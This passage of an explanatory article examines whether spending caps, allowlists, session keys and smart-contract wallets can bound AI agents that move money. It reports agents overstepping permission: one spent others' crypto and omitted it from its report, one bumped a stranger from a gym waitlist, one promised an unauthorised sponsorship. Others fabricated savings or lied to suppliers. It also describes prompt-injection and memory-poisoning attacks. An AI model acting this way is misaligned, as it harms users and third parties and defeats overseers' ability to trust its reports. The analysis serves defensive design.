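# Can cryptographic limits replace trust in AI agents that handle money?

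## What does it mean to let software spend a user's money unsupervised?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions for a user. In 2026 people and firms use agents to pay invoices, shop online and trade securities, and in a growing number of cases nobody checks a payment before it goes out. Language models make mistakes, and strangers can trick them. One response is to treat the agent as untrusted and put an enforcement layer between it and the money. This layer is a set of components that can refuse a payment whatever the agent decides. It applies written rules, called a policy, such as spending caps, expiry dates and an allowlist (a list of permitted payees). Digital signatures, programs on a blockchain or sealed hardware make the policy hard to get around. It is still unclear how much confidence in the agent such a layer can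 replace.

These agents differ from software that only gives financial advice because they can make payments. A wrong trading signal causes no loss until somebody acts on it, whereas a payment instruction transfers ownership of the money. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, defines such agents by their capacity to initiate or materially shape a transaction under delegated authority. A crude script that can move funds meets this definition, but a sophisticated customer-service chatbot that cannot create obligations does not.

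A small firm might hand its bookkeeping to an agent that pays from an account holding $50,000. Under the firm's policy, the agent may pay only twelve approved suppliers, with a limit of $1,000 per payment and $4,000 per week in total. The agent checks incoming invoices against the firm's orders and pays those that are due. The enforcement layer blocks a payment of $1,200, or one of $50 to a thirteenth company. After four payments of $1,000, the agent can pay nothing more until the next week.

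### From a model's output to a payment

A language model produces only text. When an invoice for $640 arrives, for example, the program that runs the model gives it the text of the invoice, the firm's instructions and a description of the tools it may use, one of which makes payments. The model's output includes a short structured request to call the payment tool with the supplier, amount and reference. Ordinary software reads that request and forwards it to a bank, a card network or a wallet, with the credential the payment system requires. The payment system has no access to the reasons behind the request, and it generally moves the money if the credential is valid and the funds are there.

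The credential may be a password or a card number. On a blockchain it is a private key, a very large secret number that controls an account. Software combines the key with a message, such as "pay $640 to this address", to compute a signature. Anyone can check the signature against a matching public number, and nobody without the key can feasibly forge one or alter the message without invalidating it. So a signature proves that somebody or something applied the key to exactly that message, but not that the owner wanted the payment. An agent that misreads an invoice still produces a valid signature if it holds the firm's key.

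For this reason, designers try to keep the agent away from the key. In *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*, Airre and Lijour propose an architecture in which the agent plans and reasons but can only request a payment. A separate authorisation component checks the request against limits the user registered beforehand, and fixed, non-AI code constructs the transaction only after that check.

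### Blockchains, cards and the possibility of reversal

A blockchain is a shared record of accounts and transactions that many independent computers maintain by agreeing on each addition. Several blockchains also run programs called smart contracts, which can hold funds and release them only under coded conditions. In their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) class blockchains among "trusted computers", which are systems designed so that a correctly written program does what its code specifies. Agents that pay over a blockchain mostly use stablecoins, tokens that issuers aim to keep equal in value to a national currency, usually the US dollar. Airre and Lijour put the total value of stablecoins at $305.8 billion.

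Public blockchains are attractive for AI agents partly because they are easy to start using. A conventional bank requires identity checks, account opening and an agreement about liability before anyone can transact. Gong points out that on a public blockchain, software can control an address and deal with financial programs directly. He concludes that experiments are easier to start there, not that blockchains are safer.

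That ease comes with finality, the point after which the system that carried a payment cannot reverse it. On Ethereum, a large blockchain that supports smart contracts, Airre and Lijour give about 26 seconds for a first confirmation, which is probably safe, and about 12.8 minutes for finality, which requires the agreement of two thirds of the network's validators (the participants who vote on new entries, with votes weighted by the funds they have pledged). After that, no operator can undo a mistaken transfer. Stablecoins have central issuers, and the two largest, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so at the request of sanctions authorities, but a freeze does not give the payer the money back. A cardholder, by contrast, can dispute a charge, and if the dispute succeeds, the card issuer takes the money back through the merchant's bank (a chargeback). Whether an agent's mistake can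 be reversed may therefore depend on the payment system it used.

Advertising for "agentic wallets" often confuses these ideas with independence. Allen and colleagues consider it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets a program trade and pay without a human approving each step, which is automation. It doesn't make the program more intelligent or harder to switch off, because whoever operates the servers can still shut them down. Automated payment doesn't require a blockchain either, and programs have used ordinary financial systems in the same way. The point is somewhat more credible because several of the group work for blockchain companies.

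### Why users stop approving each payment

The obvious safeguard is to have a person confirm everything. A columnist in TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* wants agents to ask permission "every single time", but concedes that this might defeat some of the appeal of an autonomous agent. For the bookkeeping firm, it would defeat most of the appeal. The owner would have to open each invoice, check the supplier and compare the amount with the order, so the agent would save only the typing. Tapping "approve" without making those checks would protect nobody.

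Very small payments show the difficulty best. The web's basic protocol has long reserved an error code, 402, for "Payment Required", in the expectation that browsers would one day pay for pages as they loaded them. According to Allen and colleagues, this failed because people found it tiresome to judge whether each page was worth a few cents, a problem that cheaper payment technology did not solve. Agents can make these judgements quickly under a policy the user sets once. The x402 protocol revives the old code for stablecoin payments between programs. Airre and Lijour report that, by the project's own count, it had carried over 35 million transactions worth about $10 million by January 2026. The average was roughly 29 cents, and no one is going to review payments that small one at a time.

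Airre and Lijour model the choice of how much money to release without review as a trade-off. A small budget B makes the agent ask for approval more often, at a cost of αB^(−β), with β between 0 and 1. A large B exposes more money, at a cost of λB. Setting aside the ceilings they also impose, the total cost is smallest at B = (αβ/λ)^(1/(1+β)). A real firm would find the constants hard to measure, so the formula is less useful for calculating a budget than for showing that it should rise with the cost of interruptions and fall as exposure becomes more dangerous. If interruptions have any cost, the best budget is above zero, so the agent can spend some money without review.

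### Who gives agents access in 2026

Financial firms differ widely on whether AI agents may spend customers' money, and the large American banks are the most restrictive. In one week of October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside agents may not move customers' money, although authorised connections may still read balances, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes how customers had often given an agent their username and password. A password carries no limits of its own, so an agent that holds one can attempt whatever the customer could. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that the reports behind the story confirmed no customer losses. Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict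 AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) reports that Bank of America will keep its restriction while it works out who is liable for a payment that an AI authorises.

Other firms let an agent prepare a transaction but leave the final approval to the customer. The German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reports that users had to approve trades and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. The British bank Starling is adding its own assistant, which sets up a payment from a spoken instruction and waits for the customer to tap the screen, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches voice payments via AI assistant*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a card wallet, initially for some paying subscribers in the United States, that hides the card details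 from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI seems to regard this as an interim stage, since The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that the company expects users eventually to pre-approve purchases within limits on amount, category or period.

Several payment companies already sell that arrangement:

- Rain, a US payments company, offers a vault that the owner fills and the agent spends from. The Paypers' *Rain launches Agent Vaults for AI agent payments* gives the company's illustration of a bakery that puts in $5,000, allows payments to suppliers only and requires approval above $1,500. Supplier bills of $640 and $800 go through automatically, and a $2,400 equipment purchase waits for the owner.
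- Wirex gives its agent, Navoka, a bank account number, a debit card and stablecoin wallets separate from the user's own. It pays invoices and contractors within limits that the user sets once, as The Paypers' *Wirex launches Navoka AI payments agent* describes, and is open by invitation only.
- Ant International has introduced a business account from which agents can move money under set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026).

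The brokers Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all launched AI trading agents for retail customers in 2026. Finder, a consumer-finance site, compared their published terms. Coinbase puts the agent in an isolated sub-account with caps on capital and trade size. Webull connects it to the customer's main account, and its disclosures describe no separate one. These are the firms' own descriptions, so they show what is on sale but don't show how well the limits work.

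### Four things to trust

A user who delegates payments relies on several things at once, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

The most obvious requirement is competence. The bookkeeping agent has to read the amount correctly, match the invoice to the right order and notice that it paid the same bill last month. It can fail at this without anyone intending harm. Finder describes a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde that sent a stranger everything it held instead of the intended small tip.

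A competent agent may also pursue the wrong goal, because its training and instructions may steer it towards something other than what the user wants. If a developer rewarded the agent for clearing invoices quickly, it might pay bills that the firm would rather dispute. Finder reports that FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, has similarly warned that a badly designed reward can lead a financial agent to make decisions that harm the investor.

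Resistance to manipulation matters because an agent reads material that other people wrote. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in an email, web page or document, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. An invoice might contain a line in tiny print saying that the supplier has changed banks and that all open balances are due today. According to Airre and Lijour, the dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to take financial action. The bookkeeping agent needs all three to do its job. A year of accurate books is decent evidence that the agent is competent, but if nobody attacked it that year, the books are almost no evidence that it can resist manipulation.

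Finally, carrying out the agent's instructions depends on the software that turns a request into a payment, the wallet, the network and the enforcement layer itself. Even if the agent makes the correct decision, the payment goes wrong if a faulty component changes the account number.

### A guarantee about payments

An enforcement layer substitutes for trust in a precise and rather narrow sense. It guarantees something about which payments can happen, whatever the agent decides. For the bookkeeping firm, let S be the set of twelve suppliers and W the amount the agent has already paid out in the current week. A payment of amount a to recipient r satisfies the policy if

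r ∈ S, a ≤ $1,000 and W + a ≤ $4,000.

The guarantee is that every payment that executes meets all of these conditions, whatever the agent outputs. Airre and Lijour define payment policies in much the same way, and they include the running total so that individually valid payments cannot add up to more than the budget.

This is attractive because it covers "every possible output", including those of an agent that has misread an invoice, has bad aims or is under an attacker's control. The firm therefore does not need to estimate how likely any of these is. Allen and colleagues argue for defences of this general kind because they think safeguards inside the model will prove inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure. Gong calls the goal bounded autonomy, meaning the widest range of economic action that a user can safely delegate.

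To guarantee that the agent's decisions are good, a system would have to check each payment against facts and wishes outside the policy, such as whether the goods arrived, whether the firm has already paid and whether it still wants the service. Suppose the agent makes two payments of $900 to the same approved supplier, one for paper that was delivered and one for a duplicate of an old invoice. Both have the same recipient r and amount a, so if the weekly total leaves room for both, the enforcement layer allows both. The second is an in-policy loss, meaning money lost through payments that each satisfy the policy. The limits cap what the firm can lose through bad judgement, bad aims or manipulation, but they don't make any of these less likely. They also make the firm more reliant on the enforcement layer, because the cap holds only if that layer works.

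Airre and Lijour try to narrow the gap by adding an independent verifier, which checks that each payment corresponds to a real invoice, quote or subscription. This would stop an agent from paying a debt it had invented. It would catch the duplicate only if somebody had recorded the first payment against the right order. A false invoice that matches a false order would still pass.

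## How do agents go wrong with money?

An agent can lose money by making a mistake, misreading its instructions, being manipulated or pursuing something its user never wanted. An enforcement layer checks only the payment, so it cannot distinguish these causes. The cause still matters to the user, because some failures end in a payment that a cap or allowlist would refuse, while others end in an ordinary-looking payment or no payment at all.

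### Sending the wrong amount

Lobstar Wilde, the trading bot that sent its whole holding to a stranger, is an unusually well-documented case of honest error because its builder published an explanation. The builder, software developer Nik Pash, ran the bot on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act as an agent. According to ForkLog, on 20 February 2026 he gave the bot a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, and told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the bot, LOBSTAR, and gave the bot 5% of the supply.

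Pash, writing as pashpashpash, describes the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The bot had formed a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money online. Then its session crashed. A session is the running conversation that the model reads each time it produces an output, and a new session starts without the old one. Pash told the bot to catch up by reading its earlier messages. It picked up the habit of tipping again, but did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens. When a man asked for 4 SOL (roughly $300) to treat his uncle's tetanus, the bot bought about that much LOBSTAR and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook the entire balance for the new purchase and sent all of it.

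OpenClaw has a safeguard against this kind of forgetting. When a conversation grows too long, the software prompts the model to save important facts to disk before shortening the text. In this case, the conversation crashed because a tool name in one request exceeded 200 characters, not because it had grown too long, so the safeguard never ran.

Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies* offers a simpler explanation, a misplaced decimal point. About 52,439 tokens would have been worth 4 SOL, and the bot sent 52.4 million. Pash's version seems more likely to me in only one relevant respect, which is that it explains why the transfer emptied the wallet. A misplaced decimal point would have done that only by coincidence.

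The size of the loss depends on when the tokens are valued. The bot posted that it had tried to send four dollars and had sent a quarter of a million, but it confused dollars with SOL and so understated the intended tip. Cryptoast also values the tokens at about $250,000 at the time of the transfer, and at more than $440,000 after the price rose. The recipient quickly sold some of them for $40,000. Either total may be more than anyone could have raised, because selling 5% of such a token's supply at once would push its price down. Pash reports that the publicity increased trading, the fees went back to the bot, and the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. He gained from the attention, so his account deserves some caution.

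A cap of $500 per payment would have stopped the transfer if it covered LOBSTAR. On the day Pash filled the wallet, it held only SOL and LOBSTAR did not yet exist, so a careful owner might have capped only SOL transfers. A dollar cap would also have needed a reliable price for LOBSTAR, which was a few days old. A list of permitted tokens would have been simpler, but it would have blocked the tips that Pash enjoyed as well as this transfer. A list of permitted recipients would also have ended the tipping, since the bot was giving money to strangers.

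### Promising money without paying it

In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small technology company in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. He asked an agent to arrange it and went to bed. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how the agent messaged people connected with the event and negotiated at length with a Swiss businessman. It secured a place by agreeing to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), against Heyneman's original instructions. He could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

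The article does not quote the instructions, so the agent may have misread a limit, lost track of it during the negotiation or treated the speaking slot as more important. In each case, a $100 cap on its wallet would not have prevented the promise, because the agent made it in a conversation and never tried to pay anybody. The cap would have protected Heyneman's balance if the agent had gone on to pay, but he would still have had to argue with the organisers about what he owed. An allowlist of payees has the same weakness.

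Andrew Lee, whose company Shortwave built the agent, suggests letting an agent draft any number of emails but not send any without a check. This would probably have caught the sponsorship, but it would also mean dozens of interruptions in a negotiation that takes dozens of messages. A narrower rule could require approval only when a message accepts a price, but then a program would have to recognise an acceptance in ordinary language, and it could make mistakes too.

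An agent that misreads instructions can do damage without promising anyone money. The Star also reports that Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta's AI laboratory, asked an agent to organise her email and it began deleting thousands of messages. Payment limits would not stop the bookkeeping agent from deleting a folder of unpaid invoices, and the firm might then face late fees and angry suppliers.

### Talking an agent into a bad deal

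For more than a year, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let people try to outwit an AI shopkeeper. In Project Vend, which it ran with the testing company Andon Labs, an agent named Claudius managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. During the first phase, in 2025, employees persuaded Claudius to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* also describes a customer who offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, an offer Claudius failed to take up. Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but its resistance to plainly dangerous requests evidently did not make it a hard bargainer.

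In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and made many other changes. The company's later report, *Project Vend* (2025), lists a customer database, a display of what each item had cost, a web browser and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. After Seymour Cash was added, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved.

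Those figures make the supervising agent look more useful than it was. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave customers back some of what they had lost elsewhere. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite having Seymour Cash as chief executive, and notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. A copy of the first AI may therefore be a poor choice for approving its payments. The experiment also doesn't show which change helped most, because several were made together and the employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

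An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to accept until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, somebody claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted one way. Claudius believed it, then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that an employee named Mihir had won the job. A rule that the agent must ask the boss offers little protection if a stranger can persuade the agent that he is the boss. A wallet that requires the owner's signature does not have this weakness, because a false claim about who is in charge cannot produce a valid signature.

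Anthropic then let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try an agent-run shop that began with $1,000. Futurism reports that the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish before it went broke. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the journalists talked the agent into giving away the console, the fish and all its stock.

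A limit on purchases by category could have kept the shop from buying a games console. An allowlist of retailers might not have, since a large retailer sells both snacks and consoles. Neither limit would have prevented the giveaways, because cutting a price to zero sends no money to anyone. In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius no means of payment, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. The agents could still give value away through discounts, refunds and store credits. To prevent that, the shop would also have needed limits on sales, such as a minimum price above cost.

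Customers in these experiments argued with the agent openly, but in a prompt injection the attacker is hidden, and the agent's user may never see the planted text. For the bookkeeping firm, an allowlist with account numbers would stop an invoice from diverting a payment to a new account, but one with only company names might not. Neither would prevent a loss that the policy allows, such as a duplicate payment to an approved supplier.

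An attacker could also try to plant a false memory. Many agents, including Lobstar Wilde, keep notes that the software loads at the start of each session. If an outsider added a false note that a supplier had already agreed to a higher price, the agent might act on it weeks later as if it had learned this itself. Checking that day's messages for suspicious text would not reveal the false note. Lobstar Wilde's mistake did not involve a planted memory, but it shows how expensive a gap in an agent's knowledge can be.

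Some attacks don't rely on deceiving the agent, so its ability to resist misleading invoices would not protect it. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) describes a vulnerability, ClawJacked, that malicious websites could use to hijack agents running on people's computers. A spending cap held outside the computer would still apply, but the hijacker might be able to change or remove one stored in the agent's settings.

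Tests of prompt injection commonly give the share of attempts that succeed, and it is easy to mistake this for the chance of a loss. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would give an attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can revise a message that failed and reuse one that worked against other agents built on the same model. A low success rate per attempt still helps, but how much depends on how many people are trying.

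### Pursuing what the user never asked for

Even when no attacker manipulates it, an agent can exceed its permission because doing so helps it finish the job. On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model was updating a crypto trading app and needed to run its code on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose tokens have little real-world value. Running code there costs small fees. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that nobody had given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend tokens. After failing to obtain free tokens, the model checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases (sets of words that unlock an account) were public, and found one with enough to cover the fees.

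According to its logs, the model considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then finished the task and left the spending out of its final report. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* notes that the model moved no tokens to another wallet and only ran up network fees, so "robbed" is a strong word. But OpenAI considered the reasoning the main risk, because the model had substituted its own estimate of harm for the owner's permission. The same reasoning could apply to an account with real money.

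A cap on the user's wallet would not have helped, because the model was spending from someone else's. Limits on the other account might have stopped it, but the user has no control over those. OpenAI responded by restricting internet access during similar tests and extending its monitoring. Payment limits need safeguards like these because they constrain an agent only if it cannot get money another way.

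In other cases, an agent does harm without making a payment, so even a spending limit of zero would not prevent it. Andrew Bird, who heads AI at an Australian firm, used an OpenClaw agent running on Claude to book gym classes. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked the agent whether he could move up. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) describes how the agent found a flaw in the booking software and removed the person in first place, which Bird had not asked it to do. He told it to undo the change, but it could not, so the other customer lost their place.

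An agent may also tell users what they want to hear. Ilan Twig, co-founder of the business-travel company Navan, warned an AI finance agent of "deadly serious" consequences if it did not find savings. Fortune reports that the agent then claimed a saving of $500,000, which it had produced by multiplying its previous result by minus one. Twig noticed when he rechecked the work before using it. If he had not, the company might have based spending decisions on savings that did not exist, and a person with full authority would have approved the payments.

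Andon Labs has tested how far agents will go for profit in a simulation called Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the standard version, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, handles failed deliveries and refund demands, and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

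In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, run competing vending machines on the same simulated street, where they could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models, and lied to suppliers.

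Breaking a price-fixing agreement is arguably better for customers than keeping it, but lying to suppliers has no such excuse. The score measures money and doesn't penalize dishonesty itself, so the result shows what a capable model may do under that incentive. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that pays a firm's bills. Claudius, the earlier shopkeeper, lost money because it was too eager to please, whereas the later model made money partly by deceiving others. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would see a great improvement. Caps and allowlists would be of little use here, since the payments could all be ordinary purchases of stock from approved suppliers.

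### How often do agents make wrong payments?

These cases show that each kind of failure can happen, but not how often. Most became public because the agent's owner or developer chose to talk about them. Pash had a popular bot to write about, and Bird described the gym booking in a blog post. A firm whose agent pays the same $90 bill twice has no such reason to publish the mistake, and may never notice it. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent large or amusing failures.

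Companies that look for failures systematically can still take months to find them. OpenAI found the wallet incident on 25 September, three months after it happened, while auditing earlier runs. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two other incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI's public list included 19 incidents by mid-October, but The Paypers notes that the company did not intend its disclosures to indicate how often such behaviour occurs. The list also depends on what an audit can find, a particular problem when an agent leaves its own misconduct out of its report.

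Public databases don't reliably show how often agents fail. The OECD entry on OpenClaw, for example, combines deleted emails, lost files and a security flaw in one record, with an AI-written summary. Counting entries like this would measure press coverage at least as much as failures.

A usable base rate would be the number of wrong payments divided by the number of all payments that agents made in similar conditions. The x402 protocol's transaction count could provide the total for very small payments, but there seems to be no reliable count of the wrong ones. Without one, an owner cannot calculate an expected loss from published figures and has to use the maximum loss that the limits allow.

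A firm can use its own records to estimate how often its agent makes mistakes. If a careful check of N independent payments finds no errors, the true error rate is below roughly 3/N with 95% confidence. After 300 clean payments, the rate could still be as high as 1%. The estimate holds only while the model, the instructions and the kinds of invoice stay the same, so a firm that switches to a new model has to start counting again.

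## How does a wallet enforce limits on an agent?

A spending limit can sit in the code of a blockchain account, in the code of the token being spent, or on a server that holds the signing key. The location determines what an attacker or a misbehaving agent would have to get around.

### What a private key allows

Blockworks' *Ethereum’s ERC-4337 Account Abstraction Smart Contract is Live* explains that most Ethereum wallets have been externally owned accounts, in which a single private key controls everything. When such an account sends a transaction, the network checks that the signature matches the account, that the sequence number is next in order and that the account can cover the transfer and the fee. The account has nowhere to store a rule about payees or weekly totals.

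If the bookkeeping firm gives its agent the private key and an instruction never to pay more than $1,000, the instruction is only text that the model reads along with each invoice. A limit in the agent's own software is somewhat better, but anyone who takes over the machine can copy the key and bypass the software. ZeroDev's *How Smart Accounts Give Onchain AI Agents Safe Permissions* (2026) advises against giving an agent unrestricted use of a private key. ZeroDev sells the alternative, but its advice follows from how signatures work.

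The wallet's balance is the one limit that always applies. An owner can put $500 into a separate account, give the agent that account's key and lose at most $500. *ERC-8199* (Kim, 2026) proposes a standard for isolating an agent's wallet in roughly this way. Isolation alone doesn't restrict who receives the money, so an agent given $1,000 to pay a bill can send it to anyone.

### A wallet whose code checks each payment

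A smart-contract wallet is a blockchain account whose own code decides which transactions are valid. The main standard for these wallets on Ethereum is ERC-4337. (An ERC is a published technical standard that wallets and applications may adopt or ignore.) Under Ethereum's *ERC-4337*, a $640 payment to a supplier goes through four steps:

1. The agent's software writes a UserOperation, a request that names the wallet, the action it should take, the most it will pay in fees and a number that prevents anyone from reusing the request. The software signs a short fingerprint of the request with the agent's key.
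2. A bundler, an operator that submits requests for many wallets together, receives the UserOperation. It runs the wallet's check on its own computer and drops the request if the check fails.
3. The bundler sends a batch of requests to EntryPoint, a contract that many wallets share. EntryPoint calls a function named `validateUserOp` in each wallet, where the wallet's code checks the signature and any rules the owner has set. The function returns a result and the period for which it is valid.
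4. Once EntryPoint has checked every request in the batch, it goes through the batch again and calls each wallet to carry out its request. The firm's wallet then calls the stablecoin's contract, which moves $640 to the supplier.

EntryPoint must skip any request that fails the wallet's check, and it may cancel the whole batch. A dishonest bundler can therefore delay or ignore a payment, but it cannot execute one that the wallet's code rejects.

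ERC-4337 specifies this sequence and leaves the rules to each wallet. A wallet could follow the standard and still approve anything that carries the right signature, which would make it no safer for an agent than a plain private key. In the retrospective *ERC-4337*, Lee (2026), who develops such wallets, lists the meaning of permissions among the things the standard left out.

### The firm's policy as a session key

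A session key is a limited, expiring signing key that a wallet accepts only for specified actions. The owner keeps a different key with full control and gives the agent only the session key. For the bookkeeping firm, which might pay in the dollar stablecoin USDC, the wallet's code could look like this:

```
session key K, expires 31 December 2026
suppliers = twelve approved addresses

validate(request):
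    if the caller is not EntryPoint:             reject
    if K did not sign the request:               reject
    if the request is not USDC.transfer(r, a):   reject
    if r is not in suppliers:                    reject
    if a > 1,000:                                reject
    approve until 31 December 2026

execute(request):
    if the caller is not EntryPoint:             reject
    if spent_this_week + a > 4,000:              reject
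    spent_this_week = spent_this_week + a
    USDC.transfer(r, a)
```

Suppose the agent has already spent $2,000 this week and requests three payments:

- **$640 to the paper supplier.** The signature, payee and amount all pass. In `execute`, the new total would be $2,640, which is under $4,000, so the payment goes out.
- **$1,200 to the paper supplier.** The signature and payee pass, but the amount exceeds $1,000 and `validate` rejects the request.
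- **$50 to a thirteenth company.** The payee is not in the list, so `validate` rejects the request before it reaches the test on the amount.

An honest bundler would drop both rejected requests before they reached the blockchain. The agent also cannot add a thirteenth supplier to the list, because the code rejects all requests from this key except USDC transfers.

The wallet checks the weekly total in `execute` because EntryPoint validates every payment in a batch before it executes any of them. Suppose the agent has spent $3,200 this week and puts two payments of $800 in one batch. If `validate` compared each payment with the total and `execute` updated it later, both payments would be checked against $3,200 and pass, bringing the week's spending to $4,800. When `execute` makes the comparison, the second payment fails because the total already includes the first.

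The same sequence can delay the effect of withdrawing an agent's permission. In the discussion below *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026), a survey of proposed standards posted on an Ethereum developers' forum, one participant asked what happens if one request in a batch freezes the permission that a later request relies on. The later request has already passed validation, so it still executes unless the wallet checks the permission again when executing it.

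### What a policy can express

The firm's code contains three kinds of rules. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, orders these kinds by how much they can express. The simplest rules state which functions an agent may call. One such rule is the line that accepts only `USDC.transfer`, which on its own would let the agent send any amount to anyone.

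Limits on a single transaction restrict its contents, such as the payee and the amount. They don't take earlier payments into account, so an agent that cannot pay $1,200 at once can pay $600 twice. Limits that depend on history prevent this by keeping a record, here `spent_this_week`. They can also cap the number of payments per hour or require a person to approve the first payment under a policy. They are harder to build correctly because every way of spending the money has to update the same record.

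A rule can also measure the wrong thing. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) sets out a standard specifically for AI agents' wallets. Its policy lists permitted actions and contracts, a maximum value per transaction and an optional daily maximum. Both maximums are in wei, the smallest unit of ether, Ethereum's own currency. But a USDC payment is a call to the USDC contract that normally carries no ether. The payee and the dollar amount are in the data attached to the call.

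A wallet that applied those fields literally could let the firm's agent send $50,000 to a stranger, because the action would be a permitted transfer, the target would be the approved USDC contract and the value would be zero wei. ERC-8196 does not require developers to decode the attached data, though a careful developer would, as the firm's code does.

ERC-8196 also makes the wallet reject an action if the agent's risk score, which comes from a separate standard, is too high. The policy field that sets the maximum score is called `minVerificationScore`, so an owner might mistake it for a minimum and set it incorrectly.

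### Allowances and delegations

Token allowances are an older and simpler way to share spending power. The firm sets an allowance in the USDC contract that lets the agent's address spend up to $4,000 from the firm's account. The contract subtracts each payment from that amount and rejects any payment larger than the remainder. This works with an ordinary account because the token's own code checks the limit. Zhang and colleagues class allowances as limits on single transactions, though the remaining amount is a simple record of past spending.

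A basic allowance has no list of payees and no cap per payment, so the agent could send the full $4,000 to a stranger at once. It also does not renew each week. The firm can enforce its policy more closely by giving the allowance to a smart contract that holds the supplier list and the caps, and letting the agent call only that contract's payment function. The remaining risks are a flaw in the contract and an allowance far larger than the firm needs.

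An owner can also grant some allowances without sending a transaction, by signing a message that somebody else submits to the blockchain. Payments under x402, the protocol for small payments between programs, can work similarly. The agent signs an authorisation and the seller's payment service submits it. An enforcement layer would miss both if it inspected only outgoing transactions, so it also has to control what the agent can sign.

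Delegation standards aim to let owners grant more detailed permissions in a form that different wallets recognise. Under ERC-7715, an application asks a wallet for a permission, and the user would see a prompt. The agent later uses the permission under *ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024), in which the owner's account authorises another contract, the Delegation Manager, to call that account. The agent presents its signed delegation together with the proposed payment. The manager validates the delegation and then triggers the payment from the owner's account (MetaMask, *Delegation Manager*).

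The owner can sign a delegation without paying a blockchain fee, and the agent can keep it until needed. But the owner depends on the delegation manager, since a faulty one could accept a delegation the owner never signed. ERC-7710 also leaves the limits to be defined by individual products such as MetaMask's, so two wallets that follow the standard may support quite different policies.

Dynamic, which makes wallet software, also lets owners sign a delegation with no restrictions, but recommends this only in trusted contexts "such as agent wallets you control". That exception is broad, because a malicious invoice can still fool an agent whose wallet the owner controls.

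*A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* searched 271 numbered standards and found none that lets an agent create a sub-agent whose permissions can never exceed its own. Its author is developing a proposal to fill this gap, so has an interest in finding it. If the bookkeeping agent hired a second agent to chase late deliveries, the firm would have to rely on a particular product to keep the two agents' combined spending under $4,000.

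### Keys that the agent never holds

The firm can instead keep the signing key away from the agent and check each payment before a signature exists. One way is to split the key between two parties that must both take part in signing. In the simplest schemes, the private key x is the sum of two random numbers, x₁ and x₂. A signature contains the number

s = k + ex,

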